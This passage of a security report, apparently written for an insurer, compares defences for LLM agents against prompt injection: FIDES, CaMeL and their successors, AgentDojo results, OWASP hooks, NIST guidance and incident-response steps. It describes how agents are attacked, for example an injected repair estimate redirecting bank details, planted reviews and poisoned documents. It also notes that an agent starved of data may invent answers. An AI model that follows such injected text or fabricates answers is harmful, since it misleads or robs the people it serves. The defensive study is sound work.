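Readers of a combination = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

If the injury team can read a medical report and all handlers can read a letter, only the injury team can read a summary of both.

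Ordinary software then enforces two rules. The assistant may take an action with real consequences only if trusted data led to the decision, and it may send data only to people on that data's list of readers. In the fraudster's attack, the assistant could not send the bank details to the false repair firm because the firm is not on the list.

When the planner needs to learn something from an untrusted letter, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A claimant could still cause a false "yes", but one bit is too small to hold an instruction. A choice from eight options carries three bits, which would be enough to sort letters by type.

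### Security gained and tasks lost

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging tool Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks. When Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The rules therefore provided the security, while hiding data in variables helped the agent complete more tasks under them.

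| Share of tasks completed, no attack | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised its completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some of the loss is intentional, because many of the bank tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The insurer would want its assistant to refuse that kind of task.

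The security result may be too favourable, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The insurer would have to label its data without knowing where attacks would come from, and one field wrongly marked as trusted could let an attack through.

CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. In *SecureClaw*'s tests (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let four attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5% of them with its rules on, about half as many as with the rules off.

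*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more positive and credits CaMeL with "comparable task performance". The two later tests contradict this, but researchers with rival systems ran both and may have set CaMeL up less well. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) adds that an overly strict defence can cause new failures, because an agent that can't get the data it needs may invent an answer.

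Newer designs try to recover the lost tasks. Randori, the LLMbda paper's system, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with rules on, and only two of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which enforces similar rules without dividing the work between a planner and an executor. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, and one attack counted as successful under the benchmark. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review recommending another, and the rules allowed the quote. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on a plan before it runs, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents working together.

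The extra cost varies widely. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history to the planner at every step. If the same ratios applied to the insurer's illustrative bill of $900 a month, the bill would rise to about $1,700 with CaMeL or $26,600 with FIDES.

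None of these designs corrects false content in a document. In the screen-based tests, a fake cookie notice and a subtly altered image still misled the agent. A false repair estimate would still produce a false summary, and a handler might act on it. FIDES also does not prevent an observer from inferring information from the order of the tool calls.

The insurer could combine designs, using a fixed plan for common jobs such as requesting documents and letting the assistant answer open-ended questions only in a mode that cannot send anything.

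### Standards for these controls

Developers need a place in the agent's software to enforce such rules. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard* defines hooks, which are points where an agent platform pauses so that separate software can check the next action. According to CIO Influence, hooks cover events such as receiving input, calling a tool, storing a memory, running code and calling another agent. The checking software can allow, deny or modify the action. OWASP announced in September 2026 that the standard had joined its generative AI security project.

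Pillar Security, which helped with the standard, explains that every deployment implements a small core and can add other parts, including one that tracks where data came from. Rules like those in FIDES would fit naturally in that part. Bargury, who co-created the standard, also runs a company that sells agent security, so that company and Pillar may both benefit if the standard spreads.

A standard hook would let the insurer keep its rules when it changes agent platforms. The insurer still has to write good rules, because a hook that allows everything gives no protection. It should also set the hook to deny actions when the checking software fails. Buyers should check which specification a product description refers to, since Microsoft publishes a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials and a similar purpose.

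NIST's work is at an earlier stage. The agency is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, into "overlays", which select and adjust the controls for a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including ones for assistants built on language models and for single agents. The project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

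NIST had aimed to publish a first draft for public comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. A year later, its project page had only a concept paper and *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), an outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies instead of writing text. The insurer therefore has no finished overlay for its assistant and should use the general catalogue in the meantime. On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and remedies for those attacks, with comments open until 18 December.

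### Controls against the four classes

Government advice is consistent with the arithmetic. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises May 2026 guidance from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies recommend least privilege, human oversight, a small blast radius and an assumption that agents will behave unexpectedly.

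| Control | Insider misuse | Supply chain poisoning | Over-privilege | Data exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permissions limited to the user and task** | Blocks data she could not open herself | Limits what bad code can reach | Removes most of it | Leaves less to steal |
| **Planning kept apart from outside text** | Little effect, because she writes the request | Stops poisoned documents from adding steps | Makes excess permissions harder to exploit | Stops injected text from choosing to send data |
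| **Data labels checked before each action** | Blocks sending to the wrong readers | Works for documents, but not for code that avoids the checks | Blocks some uses of excess permissions | Strong for emails and other tool calls |
| **Short list of outbound destinations** | Little effect on what she reads on screen | Can stop malware from sending out keys | No effect | Strong, if it applies where the request starts |
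| **Pinned, signed models and software** | Reveals an unapproved change | Blocks later tampering, but not an original backdoor | No effect | Closes one way in |
| **Separate keys for each application** | Limits what a borrowed key can do | Limits what one infected machine exposes | Makes narrow permissions easier | Limits the loss |
| **Protected logs that name the user** | Best evidence of misuse | Helps find affected systems | Shows which permissions nobody uses | Shows what left, but the log also needs protection |
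| **Human approval of outgoing messages** | Little effect if she is the approver | Catches some visible results | Limits autonomy, not access | Catches leaks a person can see |

The insurer should start by limiting permissions and outbound destinations, because an ordinary cloud team can do both and neither depends on a model detecting an attack.

### What to do first after an attack

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten practices for incidents involving advanced AI agents. During and after an incident, an organisation should keep evidence, stop the unwanted activity, check its containment before restarting, and report what happened. The guidance is mainly for companies that train or test such agents. It defines an incident as an agent acting without direction from its operator or an attacker, so a prompt injection falls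 outside the definition. The practices are still a sensible basis for the insurer's plan, which could run in this order:

1. **Stop the loss.** Close the outbound route and suspend the assistant's tools. Disable accounts instead of deleting them, so that investigators can still match names in the logs to identities.
2. **Preserve the logs.** Turn off automatic deletion, then copy the prompt, database, mail and cloud audit logs to an account that the assistant's identities can't reach. Save the poisoned document and an image of any affected machine.
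3. **Revoke keys and end live sessions.** Start with credentials that can create other credentials, then replace every key that the affected machine could read.
4. **Remove the cause.** Delete the poisoned document from the live system, along with its index entry and any copies in caches or the assistant's memory.
5. **Replace the model, if the evidence points to it.** Install a checked version on a clean machine.
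6. **Test before reconnecting.** Repeat the saved attack on an isolated copy that holds invented claims.

If an attacker is using a stolen key, the team should revoke it first, because the attacker may take more data with every minute of delay. Revoking the key doesn't erase the audit trail. After LiteLLM's October release, the attacker was testing stolen credentials within about four and a half hours, so the team should take the first three steps in the first hour. The team must not disable the encryption key that protects the logs, because nobody could then read them.

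A minor warning doesn't justify shutting everything down. Li and colleagues built a system that slows an agent after a small violation, removes file access after a moderate one and suspends the job after a severe one. It ends the job and revokes the credentials only after a critical violation. The insurer could likewise end one handler's session after an odd lookup and keep the assistant running for everyone else.

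Replacing only the keys would not stop the fraudster's attack, because nobody stole the old ones and the new ones would have the same permissions. A new model would probably read the same estimate and might also follow the instructions in it. The lasting fix is to reduce the service account's permissions and restrict the email tool.

Replacing the model makes sense if it has a backdoor, a changed chat template or tampered weights. The insurer should keep the old files for analysis, since they may be the only evidence of what the attacker changed. With a managed model service, it has no files to keep, so it should record the exact model version and run its test questions before the provider changes anything.
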